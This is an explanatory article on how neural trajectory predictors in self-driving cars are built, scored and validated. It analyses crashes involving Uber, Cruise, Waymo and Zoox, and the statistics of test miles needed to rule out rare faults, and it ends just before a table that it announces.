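# Validating and explaining neural trajectory predictors for self-driving cars before deployment

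## What a trajectory predictor does and what validating it would mean

A trajectory predictor is the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The self-driving car, which engineers call the ego vehicle, needs these forecasts because other road users keep moving while it acts. For example, a gap in the oncoming lane is only useful if it will still be there in three seconds. Most current predictors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, often millions, that training fits to recorded traffic. Engineers didn't write the rule that makes such a network forecast a swerve around a parked van, and they can't find it by reading the parameters.

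Before a company carries the public in such a car, it can validate the predictor by gathering evidence that the forecasts are good enough for safe driving. It can also explain the predictor by giving people an account of why the forecasts come out as they do. The two are connected. In their survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the lack of an interpretable decision process "a significant barrier to formal verification and safety certification". But "validated" and "explained" each cover several claims, which are easier to tell apart once the predictor's inputs and outputs are clear.

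### From sensors to a driving path

Developers have traditionally split driving into three stages (Ngiam, Caine et al., *Scene Transformer*, 2021). Perception finds and tracks objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction forecasts what the tracked road users will do. Planning then chooses a path for the self-driving car. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) notes that this modular design remains popular partly because it is easier to interpret and validate than a single large network. The planner typically solves an optimisation problem to find a path that makes progress along the route, keeps the ride smooth, obeys the vehicle's limits and stays clear of the predicted trajectories. The forecast therefore constrains the planner's choice of path, and if it wrongly shows a patch of road as empty, the planner may send the car through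 it.

The inputs to the predictor are mostly the outputs of perception. In a Waymo model that Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the predictor receives the position, heading, velocity and size of each road user at every recent time step. It also receives the road as a set of short line segments, each labelled with a type, and the past states of the traffic lights, with a confidence in each reading. A predictor like this cannot use anything that perception leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that these limited inputs contribute to a floor in their training error that more computation may not remove.

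A trajectory predictor outputs several alternative futures, or modes, usually with a probability for each. A car nearing a junction might turn or go straight, and a single best guess would hide that. Many predictors also attach an uncertainty to every point along each mode. Planners use these forecasts differently, so the same forecast can be harmless with one planner and dangerous with another. Of the two planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, one keeps only the most probable mode and relies on frequent replanning to catch mistakes. The other prepares separate contingency plans for different modes, with the first moments of all the plans identical so that the car can delay the choice.

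The division into stages has a deeper problem. Ngiam and colleagues point out that prediction and planning are not really independent, because what the ego vehicle does changes what other road users do. An approaching driver may brake if the ego vehicle edges into a junction but keep going if it waits. A forecast that ignores the ego vehicle's plan therefore describes a slightly different situation from the one the vehicle will create.

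### Four families of network

Older systems did not use machine learning. A Kalman filter, for instance, estimates a vehicle's position and speed from noisy measurements and projects its motion forward using physics alone. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (Djuric, Radosavljevic et al., 2018) compared such a filter with neural networks on data that Uber collected in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Over three seconds, the filter's average error was 1.46 metres and the best network's was 0.62 metres. The filter is fully inspectable, but it does not account for the road. The networks that replaced it fall into roughly four families, which designers often combine, and each gives an inspector something different to examine.

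**Recurrent networks** read a track frame by frame, updating a running summary called the hidden state. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) applies one to freeway traffic. The network compresses three seconds of each vehicle's track into a hidden state of 64 numbers, places these states in a grid laid over the surrounding lanes so that neighbours can influence one another, and then produces a five-second forecast. The 64 numbers have no labels, but the designers made the network also output a readable probability for each of six manoeuvres: keeping lane, changing left or changing right, each with or without braking. An engineer can see that the network assigned a high probability to a lane change, but not what in the track led to it.

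**Convolutional networks** were developed for images, so Djuric and colleagues turned the scene into an image. For each vehicle, they drew a top-down map of 300 by 300 pixels at ten centimetres a pixel, with lanes coloured by direction and vehicles' past positions shown as fading boxes. They chose a simple network partly because engineers had to be able to debug decisions made on public roads. The map makes debugging easier because anyone can inspect and alter it. The team slid a black square of 15 by 15 pixels across the map and measured how far the forecast moved. For a car cutting across oncoming traffic, the oncoming lane and the vehicles ahead mattered most, as a human driver would hope. However, the team showed this for only three scenes, and a black square on the road is unlike anything in the training data.

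**Generative networks** produce different futures by sampling. *DESIRE* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2017) observes that a network trained naively to match recorded futures will average them, so a car that might go left or right gets a forecast down the middle. It addresses this with a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, part of the network receives both the past and the true future and condenses them into a small vector, the latent variable, while a penalty keeps the distribution of these vectors close to a standard bell curve. In use, the true future is unavailable, so the program draws random vectors from the bell curve, decodes each into a trajectory, and ranks the results. An inspector can hold the scene fixed and vary the draw to see the range of futures the model allows. However, the directions of the latent variable have no predefined meaning, and a finite set of draws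 can miss unlikely futures. If the model assigns a dangerous swerve a probability of 1%, 20 independent draws will all miss it about 82% of the time.

**Transformers** use attention, which updates the internal description of each element in the scene with a weighted average over other elements. The network computes a query $Q$ for the element being updated, and a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each element it might draw on. The result is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of the key and the softmax turns the match scores between query and keys into weights that sum to one. Scene Transformer (Ngiam et al.) alternates attention across time steps with attention across road users, and lets the road users attend separately to lanes and signals. The weights measure how much, at each layer, the description of a pedestrian drew on that of an approaching van, but they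 don't explain the final forecast because they don't measure whether that information changed it.

### Forecasting traffic as a language

The current line of design descends largely from a Waymo model that Seff, Cera and colleagues presented in *MotionLM* (2023). It is a transformer that treats motion the way a language model treats text. Every half second, each road user's displacement along each of two axes takes one of 13 values, which gives a vocabulary of 13 × 13 = 169 motion tokens. A "zero" value means "repeat the previous displacement", so a car at steady speed produces a run of zeros. Writing $S$ for the scene, $a_t^n$ for the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ for everything that all modelled road users did in earlier steps, the model assigns a joint future the probability

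$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p\left(a_t^n \mid A_{<t},\,S\right).$$

Road users move independently within a single step, but each can respond at the next step to what the others just did. Seff and colleagues defend this half-second delay by noting that an alert human driver needs at least that long to release the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

Each run of the model produces one joint future for the road users. For its best results, the team ran each of eight separately trained copies 512 times and clustered the outcomes into six weighted modes. Forecasting road users together makes their predicted paths more consistent with each other. When the team removed the attention between road users during the forecast, the rate of collisions between predicted paths rose from 0.029 to 0.040.

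The newer Waymo version, which Baniodeh and colleagues trained on about 447,000 hours of human driving, forecasts 11 seconds of motion for eight road users at once from 5 seconds of history. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses the same scheme for the ego vehicle and its seven nearest neighbours, with 12 predictions for each. *INTERACT* (2026) uses a related token model to aid planning directly. For each candidate path of the ego vehicle, it overwrites the ego vehicle's tokens with that path, step by step, and simulates how the other traffic responds. This partly overcomes the separation between prediction and planning.

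This design is easier to inspect than a bare hidden state because each token is a physical displacement. At every half second, an engineer can list the moves to which the model assigned high probability for each road user and check how the list changes when another road user does something else. The list does not explain how the transformer arrived at those probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a characteristic failure of the step-by-step scheme, in which a single wrong token can put a road user in an implausible position and later tokens continue from there.

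### Prediction inside end-to-end models

In an end-to-end model, all the stages from sensor data to driving path are trained together for the final driving behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term is now used for different kinds of system. The early ones mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle and had no predictor, but many later ones keep recognisable parts. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, puts detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning into one network and connects them with learned vectors called queries. As *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains, the queries give the planner richer information about interactions between road users. They also make validation harder, because the planner may use information in them that the network's predicted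 trajectories for other road users do not show. Checking those trajectories therefore no longer checks everything the planner relied on.

Guan and colleagues distinguish between forecasting as auxiliary supervision and forecasting as an auxiliary interface. In auxiliary supervision, developers score the network's forecasts during training to improve its internal representations, then remove that output from the deployed car. An auxiliary interface keeps the forecasts visible while the car drives, so they can be monitored on the road, but this takes extra computing time. They also warn that joint training can make failures harder to debug and can let a network take shortcuts, such as relying on the ego vehicle's speed and neglecting what the cameras show.

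Commercial practice has moved in the same direction. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a foundation model trained end to end now controls Waymo's fleet. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a World Decoder that predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectories. The model keeps explicit objects and road elements alongside its learned vectors, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory it proposes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that Waymo needs this layer because a pure end-to-end network risks "black box failures". The design is sensible, but the checking layer needs validation too, because Waymo describes it as AI-based and neither of the company's posts gives figures on how often it intervenes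 or what it misses.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual test compares forecasts with what actually happened in a recording. Let $y_t$ be the true position of a road user at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_t^{\,k}$ the position in the $k$-th of $K$ modes. The two standard scores are

$$\mathrm{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{y}_t^{\,k}-y_t\right\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}=\min_{k}\left\lVert \hat{y}_T^{\,k}-y_T\right\rVert.$$

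The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the distance in metres between the true path and the closest mode, averaged over time. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance at the last moment only. Benchmarks average these errors over all road users in the test set and commonly allow six modes. MotionLM, for example, reached a minADE of 0.55 metres on Waymo's public dataset.

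Taking the minimum over modes in these formulas can hide a large error in the most probable mode. Suppose a predictor gives an oncoming car two modes: straight ahead, with probability 0.9, and a left turn across the ego vehicle's path, with probability 0.1. The car turns left. The left-turn mode is off by 0.5 metres on average and the straight one by 8 metres. The minADE is 0.5 metres, an excellent score, but a planner that acts only on the most probable mode uses a forecast that is off by 8 metres. Baniodeh and colleagues also report a version that weights each mode's error by its probability, which here gives 7.25 metres.

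Scoring against recordings in this way is an open-loop test, meaning the model's outputs cannot change what happens next. Bouzidi and colleagues observe that such benchmarks also require only one forecast per road user and scene. A car on the road makes new forecasts continuously, so a predictor that alternates between "will turn" and "will go straight" could do well on the benchmark and still make the car repeatedly brake and release.

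In a closed-loop test, the forecasts steer the ego vehicle, in simulation or on a road, so forecasting errors can affect how it drives. These tests differ in whether other road users react to the ego vehicle. Bouzidi and colleagues let the ego vehicle drive freely in simulation while all other traffic follows a recording and never reacts to it. In its 2026 post, Waymo reserves the term "closed-loop" for simulations where the surrounding traffic responds, and compares driving among replayed traffic to "stepping into a video replay". Baniodeh and colleagues mixed replayed road users with learned ones that do respond, and found that both open-loop and closed-loop scores improved as they used more computation for training. A closed-loop result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these set-ups produced it.

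### One recorded future out of many

All of these methods rely on recordings, and a recording holds only one of the futures that were possible. The driver who turned left might have waited, and perhaps would have if the lorry behind had been closer. In Deo and Trivedi's training data, each example shows only the manoeuvre that the driver performed, so the network never receives direct evidence about the others. For each example, Scene Transformer corrects only the forecast future closest to the recorded one. This preserves variety among the modes, but the distance error on that example does not train the remaining modes to be realistic.

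The limitation matters even more for testing. If a predictor gives a left turn a probability of 30%, no single scene can show whether that is right. The tester has to pool many scenes with similar forecasts and count how often the event occurred. Djuric and colleagues did a version of this for their uncertainty estimates. If the stated uncertainty is right, about 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, and the match was close for predictions three seconds ahead. Pooling works for lane-keeping in Pittsburgh, where there are millions of examples, but not for rare scenarios, which are situations so infrequent that the data contain few or no examples.

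Recordings also don't show how other road users would have reacted to actions the ego vehicle did not take. Guan and colleagues describe a logged path as what one driver did under one history of interaction, and add that the logged future may no longer be feasible after even a slight deviation. Such deviations are one source of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters in use, because small errors carry the car into positions where human drivers seldom put themselves. New cities and new sensors also cause distribution shift. To imitate such shifts, Bouzidi and colleagues trained predictors on four datasets and tested them on a fifth.

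### Three claims called "validated", two called "explained"

The weakest claim is that a predictor is accurate on average. Open-loop scores directly support this claim for traffic like that in the test set, but they barely reflect rare failures. If one test case in 10,000 involves a driver coming the wrong way down the road, and the predictor is off by 20 metres in every such case, the average error rises by only two millimetres.

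A stronger claim is that the system drives safely when a planner uses the forecasts. A more accurate predictor can still mislead the planner. Seff and colleagues fixed the path of one road user and forecast another's, first letting the forecast at each moment depend only on what the first road user had done so far, and then revealing that road user's whole future path. Compared with no information about the path, minADE fell from 0.607 metres to 0.600 in the first case and to 0.590 in the second. But suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the rear car moves forward, the front car has generally moved too. A predictor that receives the ego vehicle's plan to move off can therefore forecast that the car in front will clear the way, and the planner then drives into the back of it. The predictor has learned that the two cars move together, but it treats the rear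 car's movement as the cause of the front car's. Letting the forecast depend only on what the ego vehicle has done so far removes this particular error, though Seff and colleagues note that their own model cannot learn true causal relationships from observation alone.

The strongest claim is that the system is safe in situations absent from the data. The public presumably has this claim in mind, since a company can test and fix the familiar cases. No score on recorded traffic can establish it without a further assumption that connects the tested situations to the untested ones, such as that simulated events resemble real ones or that new situations come from the same statistical distribution as old ones.

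An explanation can identify which inputs mattered to a particular forecast, as the black square did for Djuric and colleagues. It can also describe which features of the traffic the network's internal numbers represent and how the network combines them. *Words in Motion* (2024) takes the second approach by analysing the hidden states of three motion transformers, and researchers have used tools such as control vectors and sparse autoencoders for this purpose. Dai and colleagues place some hope in language models that write a rationale alongside the forecast, but the rationale explains the forecast in either sense only if it matches the process that produced the forecast.

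Knowing that a crosswalk influenced one forecast can help a validator find a bug in that scene, but it gives little reason to expect the same influence on an unfamiliar street. An accurate account of the network's computation could in principle support conclusions about situations absent from the data, because it would describe what the network does with any input. Such an account may not exist for networks of this size.

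## Crashes in which the car predicted another road user's motion wrongly

In four incidents between 2018 and 2023, US investigators or the companies themselves traced a collision at least partly to a wrong forecast of another road user's motion. In the first, an Uber test car with a human operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The other three involved driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo, and nobody died. All these systems had already driven extensively in similar traffic, so the records help show what testing before release could have caught.

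### Tempe, 2018: a history discarded at every reclassification

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a street, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the system's moment-by-moment predictions in its investigation report, HAR-19/03.

The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its class and combined this with the object's earlier positions to generate possible paths. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" got no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but the system could still project a crossing from their measured speed as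 long as it kept classing them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
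| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The woman was crossing from the car's left to its right the whole time, but none of these forecasts had her continuing across the road. Each time the system changed her class, it treated her as a new object. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system combined that history with the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles, which was to follow the lane. Even a physics-only Kalman filter would have predicted that she would keep moving sideways if it had tracked her continuously.

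At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around an object it treated as stationary, but by 1.2 seconds that plan was no longer possible. The system then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The system was also designed not to brake hard when braking could soften an impact but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

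The prediction error was one of several failures. NTSB named as the probable cause the distraction of the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

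The predictor assumed that an object's class stays stable and that people cross at crosswalks. Both assumptions failed, and a test could easily have covered them. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators on a closed course, with motorised dummies, to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Attentive operators may have hidden this gap in the predictor by braking first.

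After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

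Uber gave more detail here than Cruise or Waymo later gave about their fixes, but the result does not show that the repair to prediction works. The September version contained other changes too, and it classified the woman correctly from early on. Keeping an object's history when its class changes matters most when classification is unstable, and classification was apparently stable in this rerun. A better test would have forced the classification to keep changing and checked whether the forecast stayed accurate.

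### A left turn in San Francisco, 2022

Most public information about the later crashes comes from recall filings. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually a software update that the company installed before filing.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, began an unprotected left turn, one made across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path, so a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a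 head-on collision. But the oncoming car then left the turn lane, went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

The prediction was wrong because it was based on the assumption that a driver in a right-turn lane will turn right. That is usually true, but the other car's speed was evidence against it. At 40 mph, a car turning a corner with a radius of 15 metres would need a sideways acceleration of about 21 metres per second squared, roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide. The other car would have had to slow down sharply before turning, and Cruise does not report whether it was slowing.

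The forecast became dangerous because the planner stopped the Cruise car for the predicted right turn, which put the car in the path of a driver going straight. Cruise says the system faced two risks and picked the one with less potential for a serious collision. That may be right, given the forecast. A planner that kept allowing for both a right turn and driving straight might have found a safer position, but the filing doesn't give the probabilities the software assigned to each.

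A pre-release test could have included this scene, since drivers often go straight from a turn-only lane. The test would have had to be closed-loop, because an open-loop score would have recorded only a few metres of error for one road user, not where the Cruise car stopped. The simulated driver would also have had to react to other cars, because the real driver may have swerved out of the turn lane in response to the car stopped ahead.

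Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area it served. It released new software on 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise writes that the update improved prediction "in various ways" and that it has "determined" the new system would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, but it does not explain how it determined this. It also does not report what the new software does when a fast driver in that lane does turn right, which the system could mispredict if the fix made it rely less on turn lanes.

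### An articulated bus, 2023

On 23 March 2023, a San Francisco city bus pulled out from a stop in front of another driverless Cruise car and then slowed down. The car braked too late and ran into the back of it at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. This was an articulated bus, made of two sections joined by a flexible connection, and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists three conditions that had to coincide for the error to occur:

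- The car's sensors first detected both sections of the bus.
- The bus then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one.
- Within a few seconds of that, the bus slowed down close to the car.

The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, although the car's sensors could detect the rear section slowing down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted motion of the front section rather than the actual motion of the rear.

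So the software gave an inference about a hidden object more weight than a measurement of a visible one. With a cruder predictor that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle, the car would probably have braked sooner. But simply removing the reasoning about hidden objects would be unsafe, because a car also needs it to predict the motion of a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van. The software lacked a rule or learned behavior for dropping the inference when measurements contradict it.

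Cruise traces the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Comparing that release with the previous one on recorded encounters might not have revealed the fault, even though Cruise had plenty of recordings because its cars met buses like this one every day. After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations and found that similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the outcome depended on the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and when the bus slowed. A test would probably have caught the error only if an engineer had already thought of hiding the front of a bus and had then varied the timing systematically.

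Cruise installed a fix on all affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash. The company reports that it tested and validated the update and that the results "indicated that this specific issue would not recur", but it does not give the number of test scenes or the pass rate. A quick fix removes a known danger, but two days is a short time to check for side effects when changing how the car predicts the motion of large vehicles, and a routine release had introduced the original fault.

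### A pickup towed backwards, struck twice

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards while driving straight along a centre turn lane. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a significant angle, so the pickup travelled at a constant slant, partly in the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both contacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries. Neither Waymo car was carrying riders.

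Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo does not describe the path that the software predicted. Vehicles usually move in the direction they face, and a towed vehicle usually follows in line behind the one pulling it. Neither was true in this scene, so expecting either could have caused the error.

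An engineer could have built this scene in a simulator, but hardly anyone would have thought of it. Towed vehicles are common enough to belong on any test list. But a pickup towed backwards, with its wheels turned, by a truck in the wrong lane is one of an enormous number of odd combinations, too many for a company to list. If Waymo had tested towed vehicles at many angles and offsets, it might have found the fault without anticipating this exact case. It is unclear from either document whether Waymo ran such tests.

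Waymo began installing an update on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January. Its service continued throughout, so its driverless cars ran software with a known fault for those nine days. This is defensible if the scene is as rare as Waymo believes. Waymo's evidence that the update worked is its statement that it developed, "rigorously" tested and validated a fix.

### Why one fleet repeats one error

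All 444 vehicles in the Waymo recall ran the affected software. Training a neural network produces one set of parameters, which the company copies to every car. Given the same input, two copies compute the same forecast, or the same range of forecasts if the design draws random samples. The second Waymo car approached the same pickup, in the same position, a few minutes after the first. Its inputs would not have been identical, but they were evidently similar enough to produce the same error. Waymo does not suggest in either document that the first contact changed how the second car drove.

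Human drivers also make mistakes, but more independently of one another. If 100 drivers pass a badly towed pickup and each has a 1% chance of misjudging it, on average one will hit it. Now suppose 100 cars from a fleet pass it, and the model they share has a 1% chance of misjudging such a scene. Usually none will hit the pickup, but if the model misjudges it, all 100 may. The expected number of collisions is the same, but the fleet's collisions are clustered.

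Cars that share software repeat an error only when the conditions that trigger it recur. Cruise's 300 recalled vehicles had the bus fault for up to ten weeks, but it caused one collision because the three conditions seldom occurred together. In Phoenix, the tow truck kept driving, so the next car encountered the same conditions.

One software release now reaches about ten times as many vehicles as in 2023. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles whose software could let them enter closed freeway construction zones. By the end of November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported a recall of all 4,488 Waymo driverless vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Both recalls concern faults that may have nothing to do with trajectory prediction.

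Cruise rightly presents the shared software as an advantage over human drivers, because a correction improves every car at once. But its software release of 12 January spread a fault in the same way. An update also may not work. NHTSA is examining whether a Waymo fix stopped the company's cars from passing stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

### What the filings leave out

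None of the recall filings identifies the type of predictor, so an outsider can't tell whether the wrong forecast came from a neural network, hand-written logic around it, or both. NTSB's account of the Tempe crash gives more detail about the rules for goals and tracking history, but it doesn't describe the model that turned those goals and histories into paths.

The missing information matters for judging the fixes, because retraining a network requires much broader testing than changing a hand-written rule. If engineers wrote a rule that ties the rear of a bus to its front, they can change it and work out which other situations it affects. If a network learned the connection from data, the fix probably involves retraining, which can alter forecasts in situations that have nothing to do with buses.

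NHTSA's form has a field for the cause of the defect. The entry is "NR", for "not reported", in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) on the left turn, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) on the bus, and Waymo's report on the pickup. Cruise explains the cause of the bus crash fairly clearly elsewhere in the filing. Waymo describes the scene its software mishandled but doesn't explain why the software did so.

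The form has no field for test results, and none of these filings includes any. The form was not designed as a safety case, and what companies must show before approval is a separate matter. But these filings are the main public record of the failures, and in each one the only evidence for the fix is the company's own statement.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edges out of a driveway and then stops, a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi may then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time. The recall for this fault covered 270 vehicles.

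Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it resumed service in slower areas, having concluded from simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It then tested an update in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers, put it through an internal safety clearance, and released it on 16 and 17 April. This timeline shows what kinds of testing took place, but not how many scenes Zoox tried or what happened in them. In the field for the cause, Zoox only repeated that the prediction was wrong and too confident, without explaining why the model was so confident.

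### "Exceptionally rare" and mostly minor

Cruise and Waymo both argue that the incidents behind their recalls were rare. Cruise reports one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns and calls it a "singular, exceptional event". For the bus collision, it cites over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind. Waymo calls the chance of meeting a vehicle towed in this way exceptionally low and stresses that both contacts were mild. This argument does not apply to the Tempe crash, which was fatal, because people routinely crossed in the middle of a block on Uber's test routes.

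The argument is partly right for the driverless cases. Each scene was unusual, and it isn't realistic to expect a driving system to have no rare failures. The companies also acted within days or weeks.

The word "minor" describes the bus and pickup crashes better than the left-turn crash. Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that the left-turn crash injured two people. McFarland (2022), in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, described the damage as "major" and the passengers' injuries as minor. Cruise pointed out that the police found the speeding driver most at fault, and it called its recall filing voluntary. But NHTSA told Shepardson that the law required the filing because the software had a safety defect.

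The severity of a crash also depends on circumstances other than the fault, such as speed, so the same wrong forecast can cause a dented fender or something much worse. A car that brakes a second late behind a bus travels about 4 metres in that second at 10 mph and about 18 metres at 40 mph.

The figures for rarity do not show how often cars running the faulty software crashed. Cruise's million driverless miles include those driven before 12 January 2023, when the bus fault did not yet exist. Only the miles from the last ten weeks count as exposure to the fault, and Cruise does not report that number. The left-turn release was three weeks old when the crash happened, and Cruise does not report how many of the 123,560 turns that release made. The companies also report collisions but not near misses, such as a car that braked late behind a bus but stopped in time.

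Even a correct rate for one kind of scene is weak evidence about overall safety. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd scene that a predictor gets wrong, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. Each kind is exceptionally rare, but the car meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. A fleet ten times as large meets them ten times as often. A recall filing covers only one kind of scene, but the public's safety depends on the total rate across all of them, including those nobody has thought of.

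In each case, the company identified the fault only after a collision. The affected Waymo software dates back as far as March 2022, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to 21 months. Cruise could estimate in simulation how rarely the bus error occurs only after its engineers had learned from a crash what to vary.

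## Waymo's fleet record: what road miles can show about rare failures

The rarer a fault is, the more test miles it takes to find, and the number soon exceeds what any test programme can drive before deployment. A large commercial fleet does reach such distances, so Waymo's record shows what hundreds of millions of driverless miles can establish. Waymo's recent recalls involve faults that this record could hardly have revealed.

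### The miles a clean record needs

Suppose a car fails in some particular way at a rate of $r$ per mile, and that each failure is independent of the others. Divide a drive of $n$ miles into $m$ short stretches. The chance of a failure on each stretch is about $rn/m$, so for large $m$ the chance of completing the whole drive without one is

$$\left(1-\frac{rn}{m}\right)^{m}\approx e^{-rn}.$$

To rule out a failure rate of $r$ per mile or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free miles that a car failing at rate $r$ would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. That chance is $e^{-rn}$ for $n$ miles, and setting it to 0.05 gives $n=(\ln 20)/r$, or about $3/r$ miles.

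In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to traffic deaths. Human drivers in the US were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 25 mph. If one death occurred, it would take about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

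A fault that occurs on average once in 20 million miles, as one triggered by a pickup towed at a slant might, is much more common than a fatal crash. But a test programme of 5 million miles has a 78% chance ($e^{-0.25}$) of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 60 million miles. Driving 5 million miles without an incident rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one in 1.7 million miles.

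The problem gets worse if there are many such faults. With 1,000 kinds, each met on average once in 20 million miles, the same programme would find about 221 and miss 779. Fixing everything it found would remove only 22% of the danger. Testers can estimate how much they have missed using a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. They divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven to estimate the combined rate of all the kinds not yet seen. In this example, about 195 kinds would turn up exactly once, giving an estimate of one failure of an unseen kind roughly every 26,000 miles, which is close to the true rate. Testers need a sensible rule for what counts as one kind of failure, and the software has to stay the same throughout.

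### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The fault that occurs once every 20 million miles would occur about 14 times over that distance. Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

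Waymo's crash counts come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car. Both rates count crashed vehicles per mile. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figure with human crashes per mile would make its crash rate relative to humans look almost twice as high as it is.

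The counts in this table follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known.

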